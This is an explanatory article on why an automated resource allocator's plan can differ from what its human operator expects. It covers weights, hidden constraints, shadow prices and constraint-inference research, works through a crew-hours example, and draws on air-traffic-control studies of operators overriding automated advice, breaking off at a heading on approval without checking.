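# When an automated resource allocator and its operator disagree about the best plan because the allocator's constraints are hidden

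## How an allocator's best plan can differ from its operator's

An automated resource allocator is software that assigns limited resources to competing tasks or people by searching for the plan that scores best. The resources may be vehicles, repair crews, hospital beds or hours on a computing cluster. Hospitals use it to fill nurses' shifts, and forestry companies use it to route log trucks. United Hatzalah, a volunteer emergency service in Israel, stations ambulances where an algorithm predicts the next calls, according to i24NEWS's *United Hatzalah deploys AI-powered ambulance network to predict medical emergencies*.

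The operator is the person who supervises the allocator, approves or changes its plans and answers for the outcome. *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) describes a simulation in which one operator supervises three unmanned aircraft and an unmanned boat. The automated planner works out which vehicle should take which task. The operator decides where to search, identifies every target, approves every weapon launch, and may accept, reject or modify the schedule. An operator overrides the allocator by rejecting or changing a proposed plan.

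Computers compare combinations of tasks and vehicles far faster than people do. The case for keeping a person in charge is that the software is brittle, by which Clare and colleagues mean that it can account only for the measurable quantities its designers chose in advance. *Optimising task allocation to balance business goals and worker well-being* (2025), which addresses the same problem among analysts in financial services, leaves the final decision to a resource manager, who may know that a certain analyst cannot take a certain task for reasons absent from the data. But the right to approve a plan does not by itself enable anyone to judge it. O'Hargan and Guerlain (2006), in *Design of a Resource Allocation Planning System*, point out that users who work out their own solution rarely have a way to compare it with the computer's, or to see which factors produced the computer's answer.

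### How the software scores a plan

*It Was a Magical Box* (Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell, 2025), an interview study of people who build optimisation models, includes a small factory problem that illustrates most of the necessary terms. The factory earns $200 on each colour printer and $70 on each black-and-white one. One team can build at most 20 colour printers a day, and another can build at most 30 black-and-white ones. Both teams need the same machine to install paper trays, which can handle 35 printers a day.

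The objective function is the formula that scores each plan. Here it is 200 times the number of colour printers plus 70 times the number of black-and-white ones. The three limits are hard constraints, conditions that every plan must meet, whatever its score. The best plan is 20 colour printers and 15 black-and-white ones, for a profit of $5,050.

A constraint is binding if removing it would change the allocator's chosen plan. The tray machine's limit is binding, since without it the factory would build 20 and 30 printers and earn $6,100. The limit of 30 black-and-white printers is not binding, because removing it would not change the plan. Suppose a manager knows what both teams can do but has never heard of the tray machine. The manager expects 20 and 30 printers, and sees the software leave half of one team's capacity idle for no apparent reason. For this manager, the machine's limit is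 a hidden constraint, meaning one that the allocator applies but the operator does not know about or cannot see affecting the plan.

A plan may break a soft constraint, but doing so worsens its score. In O'Hargan and Guerlain's nursing example, the hard constraints include the number of nurses on each shift and a daily limit on each nurse's hours, while a weekly limit and a decent gap between shifts are soft. The plan for a short-staffed ward can exceed the weekly limit if every alternative scores worse.

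The factory has only one goal, profit. Most allocators serve several, such as speed, cost and fairness between districts, and Boyd and Vandenberghe note in *Convex Optimization* that a single plan is rarely best on all of them. They call a plan Pareto optimal if no other feasible plan does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. There are typically many such plans. The standard way to choose one is to multiply a plan's score on each goal by a weight, which sets that goal's relative importance, and add the results. Two people who use different weights can choose different Pareto optimal plans, and no further calculation will show that either has made a mistake.

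### The mismatch in symbols

Write x for a plan, and F₁(x), F₂(x) and so on up to F_q(x) for how well it does on each of q goals, with higher numbers better. The allocator looks for the plan that maximises

w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + … + w_qF_q(x), over all plans x in the set X.

The w's are the weights that somebody entered into the software, and X contains every plan that meets the hard constraints in its model. Soft constraints enter the sum as penalties. The operator ranks plans by

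v₁F₁(x) + v₂F₂(x) + … + v_qF_q(x), over all plans x in the set Y,

where the v's are the operator's own weights and Y contains the plans that the operator believes possible. Goals, weights and constraints together make up a criterion, that is, everything that settles which plan counts as best for someone. A mismatch is a difference between the two criteria.

If the allocator's and operator's criteria differ only by a constraint that does not bind, both lead to the same plan, and the difference stays hidden until a busier day makes the constraint bind. Conversely, the operator may prefer a plan other than the one on the screen even when the two criteria agree on everything the formula measures, because allocation problems often have several solutions with the same calculated cost, as O'Hargan and Guerlain note.

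The second formula is an idealisation, because operators do not have a list of weights in mind. Clare and colleagues cite earlier work on satellite scheduling which concluded that a person's full objective function is hard to write down in advance, partly because people's evaluations are probably not simple sums. They also cite a study in which operators planning routes for unmanned aircraft thought less about numbers than about overall goals and tactical aims. The v's describe an operator's choices rather than the thinking behind them, and are useful for locating a disagreement.

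### Four sources of mismatch

An operator may weigh goals differently from the allocator. For example, a dispatcher may put more weight on restoring power to a hospital than the allocator's formula does. Designers usually fix the weights before anyone uses the system, but priorities change from hour to hour, so the weights can differ even if the designers chose well. They can also differ when operators have explicit instructions. Clare and colleagues describe an experiment in which people planned missions for several unmanned aircraft and were encouraged to maximise the value of the targets and minimise the time. The interface that didn't let people change the objective function produced the best plans on those two measures. Participants later confirmed that they had set their own tolerance for risk and considered other factors, so plans that scored worse on the official measures may have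 been better by the participants' own criteria. The experiment had only six participants, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

The formula may leave out a goal altogether. For example, the software might count completed jobs and travel time but not how tired the crews get. This is equivalent to giving crew fatigue a weight of zero, which can have more severe effects than a weight that is slightly too low. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a machine that works for a person who cares about L attributes of the world, using a formula that includes fewer than L of them. The attributes share a limited resource, so more of one leaves less for the rest. The paper proves that if the search settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the formula ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above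 its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to increase an attribute in the formula, and raise the score, so the search would not have finished.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that this outcome may not be bad. Much depends on how low the minimum is. An allocator whose formula omits fatigue, for example, will tend to give repair crews only the legal minimum of rest between shifts.

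A constraint may be in the allocator's model but unknown to the operator. For example, a permit limits the hours that crews may work in one district, and nobody told the dispatcher. Here X is smaller than Y. The developers whom Lawless and colleagues interviewed explain how this happens. Knowledge of a problem is scattered among business leaders, engineers and end users, so one group may supply a limit that another doesn't know about. Developers also simplify models to make them solvable in reasonable time. One common shortcut is to solve each region separately, which in effect bars crews from crossing regional boundaries, even though no manager decided on that rule.

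Finally, the operator may know a fact that the allocator lacks. For example, a bridge may have closed this morning while the allocator's map still shows it open. Y is then smaller than X. *Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling* (Abdellaoui, Boufous and colleagues, 2026), a study of log trucks in Canada, separates one-off disruptions like this from unwritten rules that planners apply every day. Because of the unwritten rules, the set of workable plans is often much smaller than the set in the model, and planners rework the software's plans by hand before any truck leaves. They make local changes under time pressure, without a view of the whole plan. An operator can therefore be right about the fact and still end up with a worse plan than the allocator would have found if it had been given the same fact.

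Facts of this kind are routinely missing from the model. A transportation analyst told Lawless and colleagues that "99% of the time, something was not included in the model", and described clients who rejected a plan because of a limit they had never mentioned. The percentage is a figure of speech from one of 15 interviewees, but several others also described clients' first accounts of a problem as vague or contradictory.

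An operator can more easily spot a constraint the software lacks than one the operator doesn't know about. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) explains why for the scheduler of NASA's Perseverance rover. If the software lacks a constraint, it puts an activity in an invalid place, and a user who inspects the schedule can usually infer the missing rule. If the software leaves an activity out because it could not satisfy some constraint, the user sees only a gap, and the cause is harder to find.

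Errors in describing the planning problem can also make the two plans differ. *The First Step of Decision Making* (2026) lists such errors, including wrong numbers, confused units and limits that point in the wrong direction. The list also includes treating a goal as a hard requirement and confusing a mandatory rule with a preference. For example, a limit on crew-hours may have begun as a manager's quarterly target. Once a programmer enters it as a hard constraint, the allocator will reject any plan that exceeds it, however high the plan scores.

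The four sources fit into a broader scheme that LaCroix (2026) sets out in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. He draws on the principal-agent problem in economics, where an agent acts on behalf of a principal, and argues that an AI system can fail its principals through its objectives, through unequal information, or through a conflict over whose interests count. Different weights and missing goals are failures of objectives, while hidden constraints and private facts are failures of information. LaCroix stresses that failures of information can cause trouble even when the objective function is perfect.

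His third heading is a reminder that the operator is seldom the only principal. The district's residents and the office that issued the permit also have a claim on what counts as a good plan. LaCroix also observes that a machine has only the values that people program into it. A dispatcher who disagrees with an allocator is therefore really disagreeing with the people who chose its formula and constraints, who may have left the organisation years ago.

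### Ten crew-hours and two districts

A small case shows how a limit can pass for a preference. A dispatcher has 10 crew-hours to divide between districts A and B. Write a for the hours that go to A and b for the hours that go to B. The dispatcher and the allocator score every plan by the same formula:

0.8 ln(a) + 0.2 ln(b).

The weights make A count four times as much as B. The natural logarithm, ln, gives diminishing returns, so going from one hour to two adds as much to the score as going from four hours to eight.

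The dispatcher knows of only one limit, the total of 10 hours. Since every extra hour helps, the best plan uses them all, and b equals 10 − a. One more hour in A then raises the score at a rate of 0.8/a and costs B at a rate of 0.2/(10 − a). The best split is the one at which the two rates are equal:

0.8/a = 0.2/(10 − a), so 0.8(10 − a) = 0.2a, so a = 8.

The dispatcher expects the plan (8, 2), with a score of about 1.80. With this formula the hours always divide in proportion to the weights, here 80 and 20 per cent, so an experienced dispatcher could guess the answer without algebra.

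The allocator returns (6, 4) because its model contains a further hard constraint, a cap of 6 hours on district A, which the dispatcher has never seen. At 6 hours in A, more time there would raise the score at a rate of 0.8/6, or about 0.133 per hour, while taking that time from B would lower it at a rate of 0.2/4, or 0.05 per hour. Without the cap, the search would continue towards 8 hours in A. The cap is binding, so the remaining 4 hours go to B, and (6, 4) is the best plan that satisfies the cap, with a score of about 1.71.

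From the split of 6 and 4 hours, the dispatcher may reasonably conclude that somebody has decided to favour district B, when in fact the weights are the ones the dispatcher would have chosen. Without a cap, hours divide in proportion to weights, so weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would produce exactly this plan (0.6/6 = 0.4/4).

The same ten hours can illustrate all four sources of mismatch. Each row of the table differs in one way from the shared starting point, which has weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and no cap.

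| What differs | Operator expects (A, B) | Allocator returns (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| The formula has weights of 0.6 and 0.4 | (8, 2) | (6, 4) |
| The formula has no term for district B | (8, 2) | (10, 0) |
| The allocator obeys an unseen cap of 6 hours on A | (8, 2) | (6, 4) |
| The operator knows that A can take only 5 hours today | (5, 5) | (8, 2) |

How the dispatcher should respond to (6, 4) depends on which row applies. If the formula undervalues district A, an override to (8, 2) corrects the error. If the cap reflects a permit, the same override sends crews to work two hours that the permit does not allow. If the permit lapsed last year and nobody deleted the cap, the override is correct, but for a reason the dispatcher does not know.

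### Goal coordination

The dispatcher and the people who set up the allocator chose identical weights, but the plan still looked wrong, so agreeing on goals at the start was not enough. Gary Klein, David Woods, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman and Paul Feltovich (2004) describe what else joint work requires in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. They argue that people who work together enter into a mostly tacit agreement to do so, which they call the Basic Compact. Each partner must be able to predict what the others will do and redirect them when conditions change. All must maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share. The compact commits the partners to some alignment of goals, which often means that one of them relaxes a short-term aim for the sake of a longer-term one. They must also keep renewing the compact, because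 they rely on each other to correct mistaken beliefs as these come to light.

Klein and his co-authors then describe ten challenges in getting a machine to do its part. One is goal negotiation. When the situation changes, the system has to convey its current and potential goals so that the right people can help settle them. Another is making its targets, capacities and upcoming actions obvious to its supervisors. They complain that traditional planning software takes in goals and puts out a plan as if the plan were complete and could handle every situation. This complaint applies well to an allocator that displays only (6, 4).

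Goal coordination is the work of making the operator's and allocator's goals compatible and noticing when they are not. It continues even after good initial weights are chosen. Abdellaoui and colleagues found that the rules log-truck planners follow change with the seasons and sometimes permanently, and that planners rarely have the skills to update the model themselves. In the crew-hours case, the goals are compatible from the start, but the dispatcher can't tell, because nothing on the screen shows that a cap explains the disagreement over the plan.

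The 2004 paper is an essay based on its authors' research into teams, with examples from airliner cockpits and an army exercise. It gives good reasons to expect trouble when a planner's workings are hidden, but it does not measure how much plans improve when they are visible. Its last challenge is that signalling, checking and explaining all take time, which partners have a duty to each other to limit. A real allocator may hold thousands of constraints, most of which do not bind on a given day, and a dispatcher with crews waiting can look at only a few of them before approving the plan.

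## Telling a different goal from a hidden constraint, and why long use may not settle it

The dispatcher in the crew-hours example expected to send 8 hours to district A and 2 to district B, but the allocator returned (6, 4). Either a formula that undervalues A or a cap on A's hours could have produced this plan, and studying it more closely won't show which one did. But the two would lead to different plans on other days, so the dispatcher can tell them apart by changing the conditions and checking what plan the allocator returns.

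### What one more hour in district A would be worth

Suppose the cap on A is k hours. While it binds, A gets k hours and B gets the rest, so the best possible score is

V(k) = 0.8 ln(k) + 0.2 ln(10 − k).

Raising k slightly changes this score at a rate of 0.8/k − 0.2/(10 − k). With the cap at 6, the rate is

0.8/6 − 0.2/4 ≈ 0.133 − 0.050 = 0.083 per hour.

This is the cap's shadow price, the rate at which the best score would rise if the binding constraint were slightly looser. Raising the cap from 6 hours to 6.1 should add about 0.0083 to the score, and it actually adds 0.0082. The estimate holds only for small changes, because the shadow price falls as the cap rises and reaches zero at 8 hours, where the cap stops binding. Raising the cap to 8 hours therefore adds about 0.09 rather than the estimated 0.17.

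A dispatcher can use a shadow price to decide whether to call the permit office about a limit. A penalty at the same price can also imitate the cap. If the cap is removed and the score drops by 0.083 for every hour spent in A, then at 6 hours, time in A adds 0.133 − 0.083 = 0.050 per hour, the same as time in B. The search therefore stops at (6, 4), as it did with the cap.

### Three allocators that return the same plan

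The dispatcher now has three candidate allocators. The reweighted one has weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and no cap. The capped one has the dispatcher's own weights, 0.8 and 0.2, but allows at most 6 hours in A. The charging one also has the dispatcher's weights but deducts 0.083 for each hour in A, perhaps because overtime costs more there. With 10 hours to divide, all three return (6, 4).

If every day has 10 hours, the dispatcher can't learn which allocator is running, even after a thousand days, because each day repeats the same observation. A dispatcher who wrongly attributes the plans to the allocator's weights will still predict every plan correctly, and may therefore believe they understand the allocator.

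Changing the number of hours separates the candidates. The reweighted allocator always divides hours 60 to 40. The capped allocator divides them 80 to 20 until A reaches 6 hours, which happens when the total is 7.5, and sends everything beyond that to B. For the charging allocator with H hours in total, the best a solves

0.8/a − 0.083 = 0.2/(H − a).

With 20 hours the answer is a = 8, since 0.8/8 − 0.083 and 0.2/12 both equal about 0.017.

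| Conditions | Reweighted (A, B) | Capped (A, B) | Charging (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | (4.2, 2.8) | (5.6, 1.4) | (4.7, 2.3) |
| 10 hours | (6, 4) | (6, 4) | (6, 4) |
| 20 hours | (12, 8) | (6, 14) | (8, 12) |
| 10 hours, weight on A doubled | (7.5, 2.5) | (6, 4) | (8.2, 1.8) |

The 7-hour row is the most useful for someone who suspects a hidden constraint. On a short day the cap doesn't bind, so the capped allocator returns exactly the 80 to 20 split that the dispatcher expected. A disagreement that disappears when resources are scarce suggests a limit, because a disagreement over weights would persist in the same proportion every day.

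The same results also show what weight on A would explain each plan if there were no cap or charge. For the reweighted allocator, that weight is always 0.6. For the capped one, it is 0.8 at 7 hours, 0.6 at 10 and 0.3 at 20. Priorities are unlikely to change that much with the length of the roster, so an implied weight that varies with the conditions suggests that something other than the weights is affecting the plan.

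### Choosing the test cases

The general rule is to list the remaining explanations, work out what each predicts, and test the conditions under which their predictions differ most. The easiest test is a what-if query, in which the dispatcher requests the plan the allocator would produce under a changed input, weight or constraint, and no crew has to move. Without a tool for such queries, the dispatcher must wait for an unusual day or search old records for one.

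Small changes often fail to show which allocator is running. Suppose the allocator can assign only whole hours. At 11 hours the capped and charging allocators both return (6, 5), so trying one extra hour doesn't distinguish them. The change has to be large enough that their predicted plans differ by more than rounding and any other noise.

The tests should also fall on both sides of the point where the suspected constraint starts to bind. Suppose the dispatcher checks only long days and sees (6, 4) at 10 hours and (6, 14) at 20. Both plans fit a cap on A, but they also fit an uncapped allocator that gives B no weight, scores A by ln(a) minus 1/6 for each hour in A, and sends the leftover hours to B. Its best value of a is 6 whenever at least 6 hours are available. A 7-hour test distinguishes them, because this allocator returns (6, 1) and the capped one returns (5.6, 1.4).

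Varying one quantity may not be enough either. If the permit limits A to 60 per cent of the day's hours rather than to 6 hours, the capped allocator returns the same plans as the reweighted one at every total. Doubling A's weight distinguishes them, because the reweighted allocator moves to (7.5, 2.5) while the capped one stays at (6, 4).

The dispatcher should change one thing at a time. If 20-hour days occur only during storms, when managers also change the priorities, an old record of a 20-hour day reflects both the longer day and the new priorities. The allocator must also stay the same between tests. Suppose it produces (6, 4) on a 10-hour day, and the permit office then raises the cap from 6 hours to 12. The next 20-hour day produces (12, 8), and the two plans are exactly what a reweighted allocator with no cap would produce.

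The operator has a shortcut on ordinary days if the software will score a plan that the operator proposes. The reweighted and charging allocators both score (8, 2) lower than (6, 4). The capped allocator's formula scores (8, 2) higher, 1.80 against 1.71, but the software still rejects it, which is direct evidence of a hard constraint.

### What a record of decisions can identify

The dispatcher's problem is a form of inverse optimisation, which starts with observed plans and looks for the objective, the constraints or both that would make those plans best. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) reviews methods for doing this. In most of this work an analyst studies people or markets, but the reasoning is the same when a person studies software.

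Chan and colleagues use the term inverse-feasible set for all the parameter values that make an observed plan exactly optimal. In the crew-hours case, let w be the weight on A, 1 − w the weight on B, and p the charge for each hour in A. Without a cap, the plan (6, 4) is optimal whenever

w/6 − p = (1 − w)/4.

This is one equation with two unknowns. The pairs (0.6, 0), (0.7, 0.042) and (0.8, 0.083) all satisfy it, and so does every point on the line between them. A second day with 10 hours gives the same equation. A day with 20 hours gives a new one, and if its plan is (8, 12), the two equations have a single solution, w = 0.8 and p = 0.083. But that solution is unique only because the analyst has already ruled out caps and every other kind of rule. An analyst can use data to narrow down the explanations being considered, but not to find one that was left out.

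According to *Inverse optimization for the recovery of constraint parameters* (2018), most earlier work in the field estimated the objective and took the set of feasible plans as fixed, leaving out unknown constraints. Given the dispatcher's 10-hour days, such a method would, like the dispatcher, mistakenly treat the 10-hour total as the only limit. It would report weights of 0.6 and 0.4 with a perfect fit.

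Estimating the objective and the constraints together is harder. At a best plan, each constraint satisfies complementary slackness, which means that either the plan is exactly at the limit or the limit's shadow price is zero. This condition is easy to use when the constraints are known, but when the limits and the objective are both unknown, the equations multiply one unknown by another. For one class of linear problems, Chan and colleagues describe a way to avoid this by adding a yes-or-no variable for each constraint to record whether it binds. Twenty constraints allow about a million patterns of yes and no, and a real allocator may have thousands of constraints.

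The same ambiguity arises in inverse reinforcement learning, a largely separate field that developed methods for inferring a reward function, the formula that scores a sequence of actions, from someone's behaviour. A formula that scores every action zero makes all behaviour optimal, so a perfect fit alone is weak evidence that the formula is the right one.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies what repeated observation can reveal about rewards that are weighted sums of measurable features. Preferring one sequence of actions to another reveals something about the weights only through the features on which the two sequences differ. Some differences can't arise in a given environment, so no amount of feedback collected there reveals anything about them. The paper proves that if a second environment allows differences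 that the original does not, even unlimited feedback from the original fails to rule out some wrong reward functions, as in the example of the thousand 10-hour days.

Larian and colleagues then built an algorithm that first picks a small set of environments exposing different constraints on the weights, then picks the feedback to collect in each. They tested it on simple simulated grids, holding some back for evaluation. On the held-back grids in one of the two test domains, the learned rewards led to no loss, while the same amount of feedback spread at random left a clear loss. The result supports choosing conditions before collecting more data, but the algorithm's teacher uses the true reward to pick lessons, whereas a dispatcher has to choose tests by comparing guesses.

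In their comparison of types of feedback, demonstrations of the best behaviour narrowed the possibilities most when the learner could have only five pieces of feedback, because each demonstration ranks one behaviour above every alternative. With unlimited feedback, comparisons between pairs did better, because they also rank the options that nobody would choose. A daily plan resembles a demonstration and a request to score (8, 2) resembles a comparison, so an operator with time for only a few queries should probably start with whole plans under very different conditions.

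### Inferring the constraints themselves

Another line of research assumes the goal is known and looks for the constraint, which fits a dispatcher who trusts the weights. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, begin with the behaviour they would expect from someone pursuing the known goal without any extra constraint. They then look for the constraint that rules out the most expected behaviour without ruling out anything the observed person did, and repeat until another constraint would improve the explanation too little.

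The dispatcher can infer the cap in the same way. On a 20-hour day, the dispatcher expects 16 hours in A and sees 6. The cap can't be 5, because the allocator used 6 hours. A cap of 7 is possible, but it doesn't explain why the allocator never used the seventh hour. A cap of 6 allows every observed plan and rules out more of the expected plans than any higher cap would.

Scobee and Sastry report that, in a simulated grid, their method failed to find a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal lay elsewhere and nobody would have made that move anyway. Likewise, a dispatcher who never has more than 7 hours to divide can't discover a 6-hour cap. The method also requires that no observed behaviour break the constraint, so a single day on which a supervisor authorised 7 hours in A would rule out the 6-hour cap. In a test with 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the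 floor, the method found only part of the obstacle and wrongly marked three spots as forbidden.

Inferring false constraints is a recurring problem because, if any constraint is allowed as an explanation, the best-fitting one forbids everything that hasn't been observed. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, counter this by watching experts pursue different goals under the same constraint. A kitchen robot should avoid breaking plates whether it is serving food or clearing up, and more tasks reveal more of what is safe. For allocators, this suggests comparing depots. If three depots with different priorities share the same permit and none ever sends more than 6 hours to A, a cap is a better explanation than three sets of weights that happen to produce the same maximum.

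Kim and colleagues also work out when observation would identify a constraint exactly. In their setting, the number of distinct expert policies must equal the number of situations multiplied by the number of possible actions. Each expert must be one that would have earned more reward by breaking the constraint, and no expert's behaviour may be a mixture of the others'. A problem with 100 situations and 5 actions would need 500 such experts. They call exact recovery "a red herring on realistic problems" and aim instead to match the experts' performance and safety. That could be enough for an operator who only needs workable plans, but not for one who has to decide whether a permit has lapsed, because that decision depends on what the constraint is.

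*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that the goal is known. It treats mixtures of behaviours already seen to be safe as safe too. In the crew-hours case, if (6, 4) and (4, 6) have both met every constraint, (5, 5) should as well, provided the constraints are limits on sums like the ones here. The dispatcher can then identify a range of permitted plans without knowing which constraints limit it. Kim and colleagues object that a learner confined to such mixtures may do badly on a new task. A dispatcher confined to them would similarly never find out that a lapsed permit now allows (8, 2).

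Researchers have studied the difference between the capped and charging allocators. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes folding the constraint into the reward as a penalty, which makes learning simpler and did not harm performance in the paper's tests. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that such a penalty can fail when conditions change. In their small example, with its free parameter set here to 0.5, one route earns 2 but passes through an unsafe spot, and a safe route earns 1. The expert takes the safe route. A penalty of 1.5 on the unsafe spot explains this choice, because it reduces the unsafe route's value to 0.5. In a new environment, the unsafe route earns 2.5 and the safe one 0.5. With the same penalty, the unsafe route now comes out ahead, 1 to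 0.5, while a ban on the unsafe spot would still exclude it.

Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in four simulated grids. The penalty needed less data to learn, but it led to unsafe routes in new grids with a higher reward for reaching the goal and less predictable movement, while the learned constraint did not. Their guarantee covers only hard constraints. With a soft constraint, a change in how the environment responds to actions can offset the learned cost of a violation, although the learned constraint still holds up better than the penalty when the reward changes. In the dispatcher example, an operator who thinks of the permit as a cost of 0.083 per hour will plan correctly on 10-hour days, but on a 20-hour day will send crews to A for 8 hours, two more than the permit allows.

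Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) present a method for learning preferences and constraints together in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*. They tested it on a mix of 20 unlabelled routes from two simulated travellers, one who preferred grass and one who preferred rocks. Neither could cross water. The method recovered both preferences and marked the water as forbidden, along with some ordinary tiles that neither traveller had visited. A threshold sets how much evidence the method needs before it declares a tile forbidden. If the threshold is too low, the method treats tiles the travellers merely disliked as forbidden, which is the reverse of the dispatcher's error. A version that assumed only one set of preferences recovered the forbidden tiles almost as well.

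Researchers still disagree about how much an observer must assume in advance. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) points out that the usual methods need somebody to separate the task from the safety rules beforehand, either by supplying the task's reward or by labelling task preferences and safety preferences differently. An operator who is unsure of both the allocator's weights and its constraints has neither the reward nor the labels.

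An inferred constraint can fit the observed behavior without being the actual rule. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that constraint inference methods tend to recover the situations from which a failure can no longer be avoided, rather than the failure itself. Suppose crews must be back at the depot within 8 hours and the drive home from A takes 2. An observer sees that no crew works in A for more than 6 hours and infers a 6-hour limit. If a new road cuts the drive to one hour, the inferred limit will be wrong even though the 8-hour rule hasn't changed.

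Well-chosen observations can still reveal a lot about hidden constraints. In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026), a program infers a robot's physical limits by watching it work with a partner. In one setting with two robot arms, the error fell from 0.190 after one demonstration to 0.009 after eight, on a scale where 0 means every constraint was correctly identified. In another setting, watching both partners roughly halved the error, because the partner's adjustments also reflected the limits. A new dispatcher might learn similarly from how an experienced colleague works around the allocator. A colleague's habits are a weaker clue, however, because the robots were physically joined and each one's movements directly affected the other's.

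### What people learn from long use

All these methods describe an ideal observer who keeps every record and considers every explanation. People do neither, and the direct evidence about them is much more limited than the mathematics.

The best-known evidence comes from aviation. In *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II* (1994), Nadine Sarter and David Woods put experienced airline pilots through a simulated flight to probe their understanding of the flight management system, the computer that helps plan and fly the route. The pilots could make the system work in standard situations, but the simulation exposed gaps in their understanding that could affect their performance in unusual situations when time was short. This fits the crew-hours example, because routine flights, like 10-hour days, give a pilot little reason to discover that a belief about the system is wrong.

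The study is strong evidence that experience can leave gaps, but it did not follow pilots over the years, so it can't show how quickly experience fills them. A flight management system also differs from an allocator whose objective function is in dispute. No published study seems to have followed the same dispatchers or schedulers for months and tested their beliefs about hidden constraints. Claims that operators will "get used to" an allocator, or that they never will, therefore rest mostly on analogy and theory.

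Theory suggests that operators can learn from use only if conditions vary enough for the rival explanations to make different predictions. A dispatcher whose daily total ranges from 5 to 20 hours has a much better chance of noticing the cap than one whose total is always 10, even over a shorter period.

The operator also needs feedback that shows whether a plan is bad or forbidden. The dispatcher learns about the cap within a minute if the software rejects an override to (8, 2) and cites the permit. If the software accepts the override and another office receives a fine three months later, the dispatcher wrongly concludes that (8, 2) works.

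The allocator must also stay the same for long enough that the operator can learn how it works. The rules that Canadian log-truck planners follow change with the seasons, as the previous section described, and a software allocator's settings can change overnight. An operator who isn't told about an update will combine observations from before and after it as if nothing had changed. Long experience may then do harm, because the operator has seen the outdated belief confirmed many times and may be slow to drop it.

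Chance variation is a poor substitute for chosen tests. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, gives the example of a self-driving car trained on records in which drivers stop for people walking dogs. The records contain no dogs on their own, so a rule of stopping only for people with dogs fits them as well as a rule of stopping for people or dogs. More records from the same streets may not help. The paper's remedy is to have the program report which features accounted for its score in a familiar case, which can expose the wrong rule before a stray dog appears. The paper tests this on reward functions in five simulated domains, with a tester who can recognise correct reasoning, which a dispatcher may not always be able to do.

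Testing an operator only on familiar plans is not enough to tell whether long use has taught them anything. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, propose four tests of how well a person understands a robot's reward function. The person describes in their own words how the robot decides, picks the relevant factors from a list and weighs them, chooses the best of several behaviours, and demonstrates the behaviour they think best. The paper proposes an experiment using these tests but reports no results.

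The crew-hours example shows why one test is not enough. In the demonstration test, a person's mark is the share of the best possible score that their plan achieves. A dispatcher who wrongly believes the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 while the capped allocator is running proposes (6, 4) at 10 hours and gets full marks. At 7 hours the dispatcher proposes (4.2, 2.8) and the allocator's plan is (5.6, 1.4), but the mark is still 0.94. The error becomes obvious at 20 hours, when the dispatcher proposes 12 hours in A, twice what the permit allows.

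## Recognising the mismatch in what operators do

Few organisations test their dispatchers on plans for 7-hour and 20-hour days, but most log which plans the operator approved or changed and how long each decision took. A mismatch may appear there as repeated overrides, or as approvals too quick to have involved checking. It may also appear outside the log, when operators work around the software or say they trust it less than before. All these signs have other causes too, and experiments give some idea of how large their effects are.

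### People sometimes reject their own plans

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, often by changing the heading or speed of one of two planes on converging paths. In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) recorded how 16 experienced controllers did this in a simulator. About three weeks later, the same controllers received suggestions that they believed came from an automated aid. Every suggestion was actually a human solution to the same conflict. Half replayed the controller's own solution, and the other half came from a colleague who had solved the conflict safely in a different way. The controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion.

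The controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues', and they answered about a second faster when the solution was their own. People seem to prefer advice that resembles their own way of working. But the controllers also rejected 64 of their own 256 solutions, and they later reported that they hadn't recognised any of them. A manager who saw only the log would find controllers overriding the software a quarter of the time and might conclude that the software had the wrong priorities.

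This gives a rough baseline for interpreting an override rate. The controllers rejected 43.4% of their colleagues' solutions. If they would have rejected 25% of any advice, only about 18 percentage points of that would be due to the difference between two people's methods. The baseline for dispatchers or ward managers could be quite different. Westin also told the controllers that the advice would always resolve the conflict but might not be the best solution, and encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred. This may have raised the number of rejections.

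In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn gave 14 controllers the same conflict four times. Seven always steered their chosen plane behind the other, four always steered it in front, and three did each twice. Westin analysed several such experiments and found that controllers were consistent in these broad choices but much less so in the details, such as whether to turn left or right and by how many degrees. Controllers could therefore reject a replay of their own solution because its details looked wrong to them at the time, even though it followed their general approach. Everyone in these experiments wanted to keep the planes safely apart. When several plans achieve the same goal about equally well, rejecting one reveals little about what the operator values.

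An organisation could measure its baseline rejection rate by occasionally mixing an operator's old plans in with the allocator's proposals, provided the operators know this happens. If operators reject 20% of their own old plans and 25% of the allocator's, the overrides are weak evidence of a mismatch. Rates of 5% and 40% would be much stronger evidence.

### Approval without checking

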